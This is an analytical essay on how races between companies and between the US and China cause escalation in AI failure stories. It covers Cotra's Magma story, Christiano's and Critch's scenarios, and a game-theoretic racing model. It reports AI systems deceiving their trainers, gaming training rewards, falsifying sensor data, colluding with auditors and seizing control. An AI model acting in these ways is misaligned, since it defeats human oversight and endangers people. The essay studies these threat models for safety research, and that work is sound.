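# Company races and the US–China race as causes of escalation in AI failure stories

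## What a race does in an AI failure story

A failure story is a concrete narrative of how advanced AI leads to catastrophe, written to inform rather than to entertain. In many of these stories, a company finds signs, but not proof, that its newest system is unsafe, and decides to continue while a rival is close behind. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a committee votes six to four to keep using a suspect system while a Chinese competitor is two months behind.

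Three terms are useful for describing this scene. A warning sign is evidence, short of proof, that an AI system is dangerous or is not doing what its makers intended. Race pressure is the push to go faster, or to spend less on safety, because a rival might get ahead. A lead is how long the front-runner could stand still before the nearest rival caught up, so the American project in that story has a lead of two months. It is often hard to tell from the plot how much of the catastrophe comes from the race and how much would have happened anyway. The race's contribution depends on when in the plot it affects events and on who is racing.

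### Why researchers write failure stories

LessWrong's *AI Risk Concrete Stories*, an index page on an online forum that hosts many of these narratives, says they are usually meant to make abstract risks more tangible. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, also wanted its *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) to test whether abstract views about the future have any plausible concrete version. The test was meant for hopeful views as well as predictions of extinction. Participants were to write a draft, ask others to comment on its realism, and revise it, repeating the process until the criticism subsided.

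Writing a plausible story about what companies will do once their systems look dangerous is harder than it sounds. Whether the writer believes they will stop or press on, the story has to show the meeting where they decide, including who speaks up, what evidence they have, and why the person in charge decides as they do. Kokotajlo and colleagues worked forward from the present, repeatedly asking what would happen next, and scrapped many drafts before they had one they found plausible.

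It also helps to consider several stories together. The essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that a remedy for one bad outcome may contribute to another: restricting the strongest AI to governments and trusted parties guards against misuse but also concentrates power. Merging all the rivals into one project has the same problem, because it would end the race but leave one small group in control.

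In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (2023), Holden Karnofsky tells of a world that tries to avert disaster and fails, but he warns that the details are very unlikely to match the future. One reader objected that the plot needs several things to go wrong together, which made the whole story seem less probable. That is a fair complaint about any detailed story, and it also explains why writers so often include a race. Thin testing, an ignored alarm and a rejected pause look like separate blunders, each needing its own bad luck, but pressure from a close rival can account for all of them.

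### Three points at which a race acts

A race can weaken safety work before anyone trains the dangerous system. Safety research needs the same engineers, chips and time as work on capabilities, and a company that fears losing first place gives it less of each. At this stage nobody has seen a danger, so the company can do this without ignoring one. Much of Karnofsky's story is a debate between two colleagues, A and B. Near its end, B asks for a larger share of budget and staff for speculative safety research, and A refuses because the company has to stay ahead.

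This neglect matters later, when a warning sign appears. In the debate, an AI has stolen money, and specialists spent about a week analysing the theft without being able to explain it. A points to a chart on which such incidents have become very rare. B answers that the systems may have learned not to get caught. The company might know who is right if it had better tools for reading a system's internals, but it has treated that research as a sideline. The evidence therefore stays ambiguous, and concern about the rival sways the decision, because the disaster A has in mind is a competitor reaching the market first.

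The race also becomes an argument against pausing. In Karnofsky's dialogue, A asks what a pause would accomplish, since some less cautious company would go ahead. B suggests asking the government to regulate every company at once, and A replies that other countries would then catch up with the United States. Regulation would answer A's first objection but not the second, because the rivals are now foreign countries instead of other companies. A could make this argument while agreeing with everything B believes about the danger.

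An invented example shows why it helps to separate doubt about the evidence from doubt about the rival. A company would lose 100 units in a catastrophe and 10 by pausing, and catastrophe follows if the danger is real and the company goes on. With no rival, the company should pause once it puts the chance of real danger above 10 per cent. If there is a rival and pausing also means losing the lead, the total loss from a pause rises to 20 units and the threshold to 20 per cent. If there is also an even chance that, when the danger is real, the rival will cause the same catastrophe anyway, a pause averts only half as much expected loss, and the threshold doubles to 40 per cent. If that chance is three in four, the threshold is 80 per cent. Above four in five, no evidence of danger, however strong, would justify a pause.

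In general, the company should be indifferent between pausing and continuing when the chance that its system is dangerous equals C / ((1 − q)L), where C is the loss from pausing, L is the loss from the catastrophe, and q is the chance that the rival causes the catastrophe even if the company pauses. Better testing helps a company judge whether its system is dangerous, but it does little to improve the company's estimate of q, which is a belief about the rival's behaviour that often nobody in the story checks.

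Rivalry is only one reason people may continue a project. A also believes that the safety training has worked, and might have continued without a rival. People may also continue for profit alone, or because a manager would lose his position if the project stopped. A useful test is to remove the rival from the story and see whether the decision still makes sense. This test is most useful for stories that unfold over years. If an AI takes over within days of its first run, nobody has time to disregard a warning, and a race explains at most why somebody built the AI. If incidents accumulate for years and deployment continues, the author needs to explain why.

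### Commercial and geopolitical races

In a commercial race, AI companies compete for customers, capital or staff, or to build the first powerful system. In a geopolitical race, states compete for military or political advantage through AI. In these stories, the states are mostly the United States and China.

Companies and states have different things to lose in a race. A company that comes second usually still has a business, because it can cut its prices, sell to other customers or catch up with its next model. A state fears that the other side will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a technological superiority large enough to let its holder dominate all others, from which the loser could not quickly recover. An author who believes that the first superhuman system wins everything will give a company race the same stakes. But the story then needs an argument that the winner really could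 dominate, which a story about market share doesn't need.

A commercial race can also have more rivals than the race between the US and China. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, gives the leading American company two domestic competitors, each one month behind. With several rivals, one company's restraint changes little, and a voluntary pact fails if any serious competitor stays out. The US and China have only each other to persuade, which should make an agreement simpler, although either can still break it alone.

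Races between governments involve more secrecy than races between companies. Companies sell what they make, so a competitor can buy access to a product and test it, though release dates are a poor guide to how far ahead a company is. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, a month after OpenAI released the comparable o1, but Kokotajlo and colleagues put the true gap at more than a month because OpenAI had probably been working on o1 for many months. A military project offers no product to test, so each government has to guess at the other's progress, and a cautious planner assumes the other side is further along than it looks.

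The two races differ most in whether anyone has the authority to stop them. A government can pass a law, require a licence or close a project, and a company that would never slow down alone may accept a rule that slows its competitors equally. Karnofsky compares such rules to the Clean Air Act. A car maker is unlikely to delay its products voluntarily while it works on pollution, but once the law requires cleaner cars, making them is part of turning a profit. No body has that kind of authority over two great powers. They can sign a treaty, but it holds only as long as both find it worth keeping and can check that the other complies. In one branch of Kokotajlo and colleagues' story, the President uses the Defense Production Act, which gives him powers over private industry, to shut down the trailing American projects with their leaders' consent, but officials see no options for stopping the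 Chinese project except sabotage or a last-minute treaty.

The company race and the US–China race do more damage together than separately. The government can intervene to curb a race between companies, but a race with China gives it a reason not to.

### Six questions for any such story

The differences above suggest what to ask of a failure story before deciding how much weight its race can bear.

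1. Who is the rival? A domestic company is within reach of a law, a foreign state is not, and an unnamed "someone else" leaves the reader unable to judge what it would do.
2. How large is the lead? A company two months ahead can pause for almost two months and still be first. Karnofsky imagines a company months ahead of its competitors putting its money, its best people and its AI systems into safety research for everyone to use. A reader asked him how such a company would know when to make the switch, and worried that every company would cast itself as the careful one and keep racing; he agreed that this was a concern. A lead helps only if somebody spends it.
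3. Who decides? It may be one executive, a committee that includes officials, or a president. Their private interests matter, since someone who would lose power by stopping has a motive that would survive the disappearance of the rival.
4. What do they fear losing? Lost revenue and foreign domination justify very different risks, and characters sometimes cite domination when revenue is what is at stake.
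5. Why does coordination fail? Coordination means slowing or stopping under an arrangement that binds rivals too, by agreement, law or treaty. The usual explanation is a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would prefer a general slowdown but each does better by racing, whatever the others do. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, strongly rejected the idea that AI companies are in this position, all wishing to slow down and all feeling forced to race. His is one insider's judgement, but it matters. If the racers want to race, a way of verifying promises will not produce any promises to verify.
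6. Does anyone try restraint? Unilateral restraint means slowing or stopping without any promise that rivals will do the same. A story in which somebody tries it and loses everything is making a different claim from one in which the characters dismiss it in a sentence.

The fifth question can have a surprising answer. In *AI 2027*, China is three months behind and frightened, and it offers large concessions for a pause. The American leaders refuse because they are winning, so distrust of a rival who would never stop cannot explain their refusal.

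### Assumed and explained races

Some stories don't answer the six questions and were never meant to. Their race is assumed, meaning that the story takes it as a premise without giving the racers' reasons. In an explained race, the plot supplies the causes: who the rival is, how close it is, and what would follow from losing. The clearest case of an assumed race is Ajeya Cotra's 2022 story of a company called Magma, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. Cotra adopts a "racing forward" assumption and writes that she does so as a starting point for discussion, not because she believes it.

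Whether a story assumes its race or explains it affects what evidence can count against the story. A story that assumes a race is a conditional claim about what would happen if companies kept going. Evidence that real companies sometimes stop may make the story less relevant, but does not refute it. Nor is the story evidence that companies will keep going, since the author assumed that from the start. An author who explains the race makes more claims that events can prove wrong, such as that the leader is a certain number of months ahead, that a rival would not pause, or that the leader would not ask it to.

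Many stories fall in between. Karnofsky's A cites rivals as the reason for every refusal, which makes the race seem explained, but A never says how far behind the competitors are or how anyone knows what they would do. When A asks whether a foreign ruler would obey an American rule, the text has a placeholder for an authoritarian figure from another country instead of a name.

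## 2013–2021: a model of racing teams and the first stories of market pressure

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) offers an early explanation of why racing teams neglect safety. In its short mathematical model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The paper began as a technical report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016. Later AI failure stories rely on similar reasoning, usually without the mathematics.

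### How racing teams choose their level of safety

Each of n teams has a capability, c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works as intended with probability s, the winning team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

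The size of μ, the upper limit on teams' capabilities, determines how much skill matters. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. This seldom changes who wins if capabilities range up to 10, but it nearly always does if they range only up to 0.1.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

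Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own. In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. This resembles the situation in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. The teams are then all in the same position, so they choose the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n. Now suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

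- Its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ.
- Its own win is worth s on average and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so taking a win from a rival gains it se. The expected benefit of the cut is therefore εse/μ.
- It had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. The expected cost is ε/n.

The team has no reason to change its safety level when the gain from doing so equals the loss, which happens when se/μ = 1/n, or s = μ/(ne). Safety can't exceed 1, so the full answer is s = min(1, μ/(ne)). The paper gives the same formula, and a disaster probability of 1 − μ/(ne) when μ is smaller than ne.

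If all the teams start above this level of safety, each gains by cutting precautions a little, and the others then do the same. They stop before safety reaches zero because, as safety falls, a win becomes more likely to end in disaster. A team therefore gains less by taking a win from a rival, while each further cut adds as much risk as before. The teams abandon nearly all precautions only when skill hardly matters, with μ close to 0.

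An example with invented numbers shows that having more rivals can raise the risk as much as having more hostile ones. Let μ = 1. Two fully hostile states (n = 2, e = 1) each choose s = 1/(2 × 1) = 0.5. Five mildly hostile firms (n = 5, e = 0.4) each choose s = 1/(5 × 0.4) = 0.5. Each race has a 50% chance of disaster. The firms take the same risks as the states even though they would be fairly content with a rival's safe AI, which they value at 0.6. With five firms competing, each is unlikely to win, so it expects to bear less of the risk it adds.

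These two races need different remedies. If the five firms merged into two and their enmity stayed the same, ne would fall to 0.8 and both would choose complete safety. The two states could reduce their number only by merging into one, but they would also choose complete safety if their enmity fell to 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging mergers and building trust, for instance by sharing technology or agreeing on common aims.

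### Why knowing more can raise the danger

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. When everyone's capability is public, the most capable team wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. That would be worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win would be worth s(1 − e). The leader therefore chooses Δ/e, the highest safety at which the runner-up gains nothing by overtaking, or complete safety if Δ/e exceeds 1.

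A hostile state with a lead of 0.2 therefore chooses a safety level of only 0.2, while one with a lead of 1 takes no risk at all. Knowledge lets a team that is far ahead relax, but close rivals also learn that they are close. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for the same two races, still with μ = 1:

| What each team knows | Two hostile states | Five mildly hostile firms |
|---|---|---|
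| Nobody's capability | 50% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 68% |
| Everybody's capability | 67% | 60% |

Complete ignorance is always the safest condition in the model. Whether private or public knowledge is worse depends on the other parameters. Public knowledge is safer for the mildly hostile firms in the table, but private knowledge is safer when enmity is at its maximum and skill matters more than it does for those firms. More teams usually mean more danger, but if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, extra teams reduce the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team rarely wins against a large field.

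This isn't a good argument for secrecy between the United States and China. Ignorant teams in the model still know the odds exactly, whereas a military planner who overestimates a hidden rival might cut safety more than if the rival were visible. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can undermine trust and make agreements harder to reach.

### What the model leaves out

No team in the model can decline to race, and even one that chooses complete safety is still building AI. Writers in 2022 and 2023 would dispute this assumption, arguing that developers can choose not to race. The teams also cannot bargain. In both examples, a binding promise of complete safety would double every team's expected payoff, from 0.25 to 0.5 for the states and from 0.34 to 0.68 for the firms. The model shows why such a promise would need enforcement but includes no enforcer. Armstrong and colleagues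 mention agreements as a way out of the equilibrium.

In *AI arms race*, a discussion on LessWrong, a reader suggested adding a government regulator to the model. The reader also thought that teams might need some safety precautions just to make their systems work in the real world. If so, teams would have less reason to cut precautions than they do in the model.

The race also happens only once, so nobody can punish a team that broke an earlier promise or learn from a small accident. The prize goes to a single winner. If the teams could share it, each would lose less if a rival won, which would have the same effect as lower enmity.

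The model also has no warning signs. Every team knows exactly how much risk it is taking and accepts it, whereas people in the later stories mostly can't tell how much danger they are in.

### Christiano's stories of lost control

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a gradual catastrophe with no finish line and no single winner. His starting point is that machine learning works best on goals that people can measure quickly. For example, it is easier to train a system to persuade people than to help them work out what is true, and easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime. Companies, investors and governments hand more decisions to systems that pursue such measures, and human judgement gradually becomes too weak to compete with them.

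At first, people notice when a measure goes wrong and improve it. Later the economy becomes so complicated that they need automated systems to improve the measures, and those systems also pursue something measurable. Companies still make profits, but increasingly by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Some states try to slow down, but they "rapidly fall behind economically and militarily", Christiano writes. Meanwhile many people are getting richer, and informed observers disagree about whether anything is wrong.

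The second half of the story adds systems that seek influence for its own sake. Such a system does well in training because that gains it influence. Now and then one fails badly, for example when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears. Prevention is expensive, so society may wait for a clear warning before acting. But if people handle the small failures well, there may be no medium-sized failure to provide that warning. Eventually a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster sets off many failures at once, and the systems stop cooperating because they no longer need to.

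In Christiano's story, a country with no rivals could still train its systems on bad measures and lose track of what they were doing, so competition isn't the root of the problem. Rivals keep a country from stopping, because one that stops gets poorer and weaker while the others go on. Christiano gives this argument one sentence. He doesn't name the rivals, give any of them a measurable lead, or identify anyone who decides to continue. He also doesn't say why the states that want to slow down fail to form a bloc. He includes unilateral restraint but assumes that it fails, so the race is mostly assumed too.

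The race plays a larger part in Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). In an "outer" alignment failure, systems faithfully pursue the goal they were trained on, but that goal was the wrong one. In the story, automated systems run factories, design weapons and direct investment, and investors are afraid of missing the boom. The American defence establishment doesn't know what a war would now look like. Its top priority is for the boom to go as fast in the United States as in China, because falling even a few years behind could make the country irrelevant.

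Soon nobody can judge a factory design or a war plan on its merits, so people judge by results, and some results turn out to be fake. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city and corrupt the communications so that everything there seems fine. People notice these warning signs and respond sensibly. They penalise systems for frauds discovered later, install more cameras, and audit the auditors, and these fixes work for years.

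By now many people are frightened. They could still shut down the new factories while experts investigate, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant. American AI systems can forecast what would happen if the US stopped and China did not. The safety rules that pass are mainly those that don't reduce American competitiveness. States sign treaties whose workings no human understands, and people trust them because nobody is dying. In the end the machines disable the sensors or seize them, feed them false good news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

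Here the rival is China, and Americans fear losing military standing. The story doesn't give the size of anyone's lead. Restraint fails because of a forecast made by systems whose reasoning people can no longer check. The decision to continue is spread across investors, officials and generals, and they never hold a meeting where someone could vote against it. States can evidently make treaties, but the story includes no attempt at the one that would matter most, a joint shutdown while people could still understand what they were shutting down. It therefore only partly explains why coordination fails.

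Without China, the Americans could have stopped safely, but they might not have chosen to, since the boom is also building beautiful homes and most people are happy with it. Christiano thinks the story makes alignment harder and society more competent than he expects. He leaves open whether competition between the two countries would cause very fast adoption, and says a slower transition would make the story much less frightening because people would have time to solve the problems.

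### Critch's production web

A week before Christiano published his second story, Andrew Critch set out a similar one in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Critch, whose research interests include easing race dynamics between companies and nations, puts competition at the centre of the plot. His main story, the "production web", runs as follows.

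1. Software firms sell a management assistant that runs a company better than its managers do. Companies that don't use it heavily fall behind.
2. The most automated companies strike deals fastest and begin to trade with one another. Suppliers of materials, builders, utilities and robot factories form a web that can run without outside companies.
3. A company in the web develops an engineering assistant, which improves the management assistant. Within a few years software and robots replace the human staff at most of these companies, who leave with generous retirement packages.
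4. Banks are too slow for the web, so it switches to digital currencies and regulators lose the paper trail. Antitrust law is little help, because it looks for harm to consumers and consumers are getting cheap goods.
5. People eventually agree that the companies' objectives threaten human survival. By then the factories are well defended and supply everyone's basic needs.
6. The companies use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

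Critch then rewrites the story so that engineers lose their jobs before managers, or so that banks automate instead of being bypassed, but the ending stays the same. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that reaches the same result whoever carries out each step. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, explains it more by the structure of the market, such as whether there are monopolies or unions and where regulation fits in, than by what any particular firm does. If Critch is right, a company that found clear evidence of danger would achieve almost nothing by pausing, since its competitors would produce the same catastrophe without it.

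Critch cites the 2013 model as an example of such a process, in which companies that keep their safety standards fall behind. This picture is harsher than the model's equilibrium, where safety settles at a stable level and a team that went below it would be worse off. He also acknowledges research showing that competition has sometimes raised standards.

The rivals in the production web are companies in nearly every industry, and each fears losing business. None of them needs a lasting lead. Boards give up control gradually, without any executive facing a single fateful choice, and they can't tell whether the companies are still serving people or only keeping them content.

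In the version with the adaptable banks, governments demand detailed reports from the automated companies, but some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries either follow or lose importance. This is a serious problem for anyone who expects states to regulate a race between companies, because here states compete for the companies' business. When citizens later ask for a shutdown, carrying it out would mean civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. Nobody successfully restrains the web, but Critch never shows a group of large countries trying a common rule early.

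He also tells two short stories about war between states. In both, two countries build systems to detect an attack and promise to answer one with total destruction. A false alarm then starts a war that kills everyone, whether the order comes from a machine or from an officer following instructions. The countries are geopolitical rivals but hardly in a race, since neither needs to be ahead. The war happens because each deters the other with a threat it must carry out quickly.

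### Would aligned AI let people escape?

In the discussion under Critch's post, Christiano asked why the companies' shareholders end up with nothing. He agreed that competition could force companies to automate and invest as efficiently as possible, but said it doesn't determine what happens to the proceeds. A company whose AI was aligned with its owners could grow as fast as its rivals and then spend its wealth on what the owners wanted, including food and air.

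Christiano also thought that caring about people would cost a company very little. He estimated that someone who saves 95 per cent of their income, in a world where the average is 99 per cent, would lose about half their share of the world's wealth while the economy grew ten-thousandfold. If wealth grows in proportion to the saving rate, the loss is closer to a third, which strengthens his point.

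Critch replied that the boards themselves would ask for less control. At first an automated chief executive would check its decisions with the board. Then the board would find that these meetings made the company slower than its competitors, and would tell the executive to go ahead without them, even if it warned that its decisions would drift from what the board wanted. Every board would wish the others would stop, but they would fail to agree on this, and antitrust law might hinder an agreement. Critch considers such an executive reasonably well aligned, since it follows instructions in a bad environment, but Christiano considers an AI that keeps its owners satisfied from day to day while leading them to their deaths a standard example of misalignment.

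This dispute is partly about a word and partly about whether an honest and capable assistant would help its owners out of the trap. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, argued that people with AI systems aligned to them could ask those systems to design ways of cooperating. Carl Shulman, who co-developed the 2013 model, made a political version of the argument. By his figures, the United States, its main allies and China together produce about two fifths of the world's output, and AI and computing are even more concentrated. These governments already regulate companies for much smaller reasons than human extinction, and they have avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons. He argued that aligned AI advisers would tell leaders that carrying on meant death for everyone, including them, and that there are few enough powers to make a deal.

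Shulman's argument is persuasive against the production web as Critch wrote it, where governments have years to notice what is happening. But Shulman acknowledged that tiny firms or countries might catch up with the great powers before anyone could stop them. He also acknowledged that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks despite good advice, though he thought they probably wouldn't. Critch was less confident, and gave at least a 10 per cent chance to a race to the bottom between two or more cultures that ends in human extinction this century, and at most about 3 per cent to a takeover by a single AI system or group.

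One participant described a case in which the AI advisers are well-meaning but incompetent. Leaders let the systems handle military strategy because they do well at everything else. The systems recommend hair-trigger commitments that they mistakenly rate as safe, and these lead to war. Shulman doubted that leaders would irreversibly hand over such decisions to systems so bad at forecasting disaster. The reply was that leaders might misjudge their systems' competence, especially if competition with a rival pushed them to deploy before testing it.

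Good AI advisers could help to end a race, but the race may determine whether anyone has them. A company that cuts its safety work to stay ahead may be unable to trust its AI's advice about stopping. Shulman said that competitive pressure was the main reason people would give poorly aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe, and he expected the more important coordination problems to come earlier, among the humans developing AI.

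Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, observed that Critch's story and Christiano's second one both need a failure of alignment and a failure of coordination, and that neither story is very plausible without both failures. Critch agreed. Another reader objected to the strength of the market pressure. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can turn against automation, so the slowest adopters may survive longer than they do in the production web story.

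### Kokotajlo's 2026, with hardly any race

Later in 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, published *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), a story that worked forward year by year from 2022 to 2026. He included dates and numbers, which he thought Christiano's story lacked.

China appears in the story, but competition with it doesn't lead anyone to speed up AI work or skip a safety test. In 2024 the United States and China fight a "chip battle" with export controls and tariffs, which hardly slows progress in hardware, partly because AI now helps to design chips. The Chinese Communist Party is keener on automated propaganda than Western governments, and its success in Xinjiang and Hong Kong leads it to expect that it can safely annex Taiwan sooner. By 2026 it controls one of four separate territories on the internet, and the chatbots there are generally less advanced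 than Western ones.

Rivalry between companies plays an even smaller part. OpenAI, Google, Facebook and DeepMind all have similar giant models in 2022, but no company fears that another will reach a decisive breakthrough first. In 2024 they stop building substantially larger models and spend their money on refining the ones they have, which companies in a desperate race would be unlikely to do.

People still disregard warning signs. In 2025 researchers find that some AI systems, in contrived tests, press buttons marked "kill all humans" or lie about how dangerous a proposed AI design is. The press covers the findings, but little changes, because other tests show the same kind of system refusing to press the button or professing a religion. The results are so erratic that anyone can find support for any view. This makes the evidence easy to dismiss, which is enough to explain why people ignore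 the warnings, even without a rival.

In *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander (2025) praised the forecast as remarkably accurate overall but noted that it placed the chip battle in mid-2024, whereas the United States had restricted chip exports to China in late 2022.

The story ends before anyone has a system worth racing for. Kokotajlo later explained that his unfinished draft for 2027 included an AI takeover, and that he had published the earlier years because he found the takeover difficult and confusing to write. He and colleagues eventually wrote a new account of 2027, in which the Chinese rival is central to the plot.

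## 2022: Ajeya Cotra's story of the company Magma

In July 2022 Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published a story that, unlike Kokotajlo's, continues as far as an AI takeover. *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* follows a company, Magma, that trains a single AI model, Alex, and loses control of it. "Transformative AI" here means AI that speeds up science and technology so much that the world becomes unfamiliar. Cotra kept the story manageable by deciding in advance how people would behave. Magma never pauses, and no competitor or government has a part in the plot.

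### Three premises

Her claim is conditional. She thinks an AI takeover is more likely than not if three premises all hold:

- Racing forward: AI companies try as hard as they can to build the most powerful models possible, and they don't pause before those models could defeat all of humanity combined.
- The training method scales far: the method is "human feedback on diverse tasks", in which a company sets a model many kinds of work and rewards the results that people judge to be good. With larger models and harder tasks, it eventually produces a model that can do frontier science by itself.
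- Naive safety effort: companies work hard to make their models behave well from day to day, but take only the most obvious precautions against a takeover.

Cotra finds the premise about training plausible enough to be worth examining. She assumes racing forward and the naive safety effort only as starting points for discussion, and she repeats this so often that one reader complained. In her experience, conversations about how likely a takeover was tended to turn into conversations about how people would respond to warning signs. She wanted to set that subject aside and work out what would happen if nobody took special precautions.

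The "racing forward" premise is that Magma doesn't stop. The name is a little misleading, because a monopoly with no competitors could behave in the same way. Magma has commercial aims, but the story doesn't depict a commercial race. The plot contains no rival company, Magma has no measurable lead over anyone, and nobody at Magma mentions a competitor when deciding what to do.

### From training to takeover

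Magma wants its model, Alex, to do everything a scientist does at a desk. Alex first learns to predict text and video, and then to imitate how people use a computer. It then trains on a long series of tasks, such as mathematics, games, programming and business advice, with rewards based on human judgments and automatic scores. Magma trains Alex to make creative long-range plans because that ability is very useful in research.

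By the end of training, Alex knows that it is a model in training and understands its judges' blind spots. Deceit sometimes gets it more reward than honesty. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training such a model in the 1400s. If the model worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would get more reward by keeping quiet. Alex learns to look as good as possible and to cheat when cheating increases its reward, which Cotra calls playing the training game. Magma's staff penalise any bad behaviour they find, add similar situations to the training, and test again, until Alex passes every safety test they can devise.

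Magma then connects hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of Alex to the internet and sets them to work on research. The copies design better chips, earn money to buy more hardware, and find ways to improve their own training, so they quickly become more numerous and more capable. Magma's researchers soon struggle to follow what is happening, like someone from 1700 watching a sped-up film of everything that happened up to 2022. They can still reward Alex, but based only on crude signs, such as whether profits are rising.

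At this point Alex could get more reward by seizing the machinery that records its rewards than by continuing to please people, and it would have to defend that machinery against anyone who tried to take it back. Cotra thinks a model with different aims would probably try to take over too, since it could pursue almost any aim better without human control.

Cotra also considers what happens if Alex tries to seize power too early and Magma catches it. Magma's easiest response is to penalise Alex heavily and train it further against similar behaviour. This teaches Alex to avoid anything that people could discover and punish later. Alex would still have reason to attempt a sudden coup that would succeed, because nobody could punish it afterwards. Magma's response therefore makes another warning sign less likely without removing the danger.

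Cotra's story is simpler and faster than her forecast. She gave transformative AI more than a 5 per cent chance of arriving within ten years, but thought it more likely that companies would improve and release their models gradually over a longer period.

### Her reasons for expecting a race

Cotra sets the question of racing aside but returns to it in three places. When she explains the premise, she says that many safety researchers hope companies will push ahead until they reach a danger zone and then become more careful. She is less optimistic because, if enormously powerful AI is possible, she expects someone, "perhaps an authoritarian government", to race for it and everyone else to feel at least some pressure to get there first. Her worry is as much about states as about companies, though she names no country. She thinks people across the world could coordinate to be more careful, but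 that this would take a lot of preparation and would be much more likely if they agreed about the risks of racing.

Cotra returns to competition in a footnote about warning signs. Magma could respond to a failed coup by shutting Alex down, but it could lose a great deal by doing so. Unless Magma's lead is unlimited, if it holds Alex back for good, somebody else will probably deploy a similar system, perhaps a more dangerous one. In the formula for when to pause, this means a high value of q, the chance that a rival causes the catastrophe anyway. If the rival's system is more dangerous, a pause could even look reckless. But nobody at Magma makes this calculation in the story, and she doesn't estimate how likely the rival is to go ahead.

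Near the end, Cotra describes how competition could affect people's judgement. A company or country that pulled ahead might gain a drastic economic or military advantage, and AI-driven research would leave less time for each decision. Under these pressures, she expects people to tend to interpret ambiguous evidence optimistically. They might require unmistakable proof before holding back a model, and might never get it.

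Cotra adds that the "racing forward" assumption might turn out to be accurate after all, and that "naive safety effort" might then be accurate too, because the least cautious developers would be in front. This makes the story more likely than it seems when the two assumptions are judged separately. If each had a 30 per cent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance of both being true would be 9 per cent. But if a race raised the chance of a naive safety effort to 80 per cent, the chance of both would be 24 per cent.

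These passages supply some motives, but Cotra still assumes the race rather than explaining it. She doesn't identify the rival, say how close it is, or show anyone trying to reach an agreement with it.

### Which steps need a rival

Removing the rival would affect some steps in the story more directly than others. Alex learns to deceive and seizes control because of its training and abilities, so rivalry affects these two steps only indirectly. The other four steps are decisions by Magma.

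| Magma's decision | Without a rival, if Magma sees no danger | What a close rival adds |
|---|---|---|
| To train a model that could overpower humanity | It would probably do so for the profits and discoveries | A reason not to settle for a weaker, safer model |
| To rely on ordinary safety training | It would, because the training fixes every fault anyone can see | Less time and money for better methods |
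| To release a vast number of copies | It would, because the copies are useful and pass every test | Pressure to release them sooner |
| To punish a failed coup and carry on | It might, if it believed the punishment had worked | A reason to carry on even if it doubted this |

A company that sees no danger would make the first three decisions even without a rival, though competition could make it act faster or spend less on safety. The company's calm becomes hard to believe only after the failed coup, when Magma has caught its own product planning violence or breaking through its security. Some managers would accept a graph showing that such incidents had become rare, but others would want to shut Alex down, and pressure from a close competitor could decide which side wins.

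Cotra's main explanation for why a real company might go ahead is also that it would believe its model was safe. She thinks ordinary safety training is enough to make a model saleable, since it can deal with prejudiced speech, harmful advice and accidental deletion of a whole codebase. Many researchers thought a takeover was unlikely and expected the same methods to prevent one. A company could therefore care a great deal about safety, do everything its customers asked, and deploy Alex in good faith.

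Such a company needs to be persuaded, ideally by an experiment that both sides would accept as fair. Cotra doubted that one was available, because people can't safely give a powerful model a real chance to take over, and a clever model might recognise a fake one. A company that understood the danger but feared being overtaken would need something else, such as a longer lead or a binding agreement. It might also refuse to race, a choice that Katja Grace, the founder of AI Impacts, defended later that year.

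### Readers' doubts about racing forward

In the LessWrong discussion of the story, one reader tried to answer it as an optimistic machine-learning researcher would. The reader said such a researcher would find the mass release of Alex the least believable part, because executives at large technology companies were already terrified that releasing open-ended models would bring legal liability and bad publicity. If so, a company can be hurt by releasing a model too early as well as too late, and it might hold back its best model even if it had no concern about a takeover.

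That was a reasonable description of the big companies in the summer of 2022. But OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Microsoft and Google announced their own chatbots within months, so the companies feared being left behind more than they feared embarrassment. The reader's point may still hold better for a million copies of a model with access to bank accounts and laboratories, which are a much bigger risk than a chatbot.

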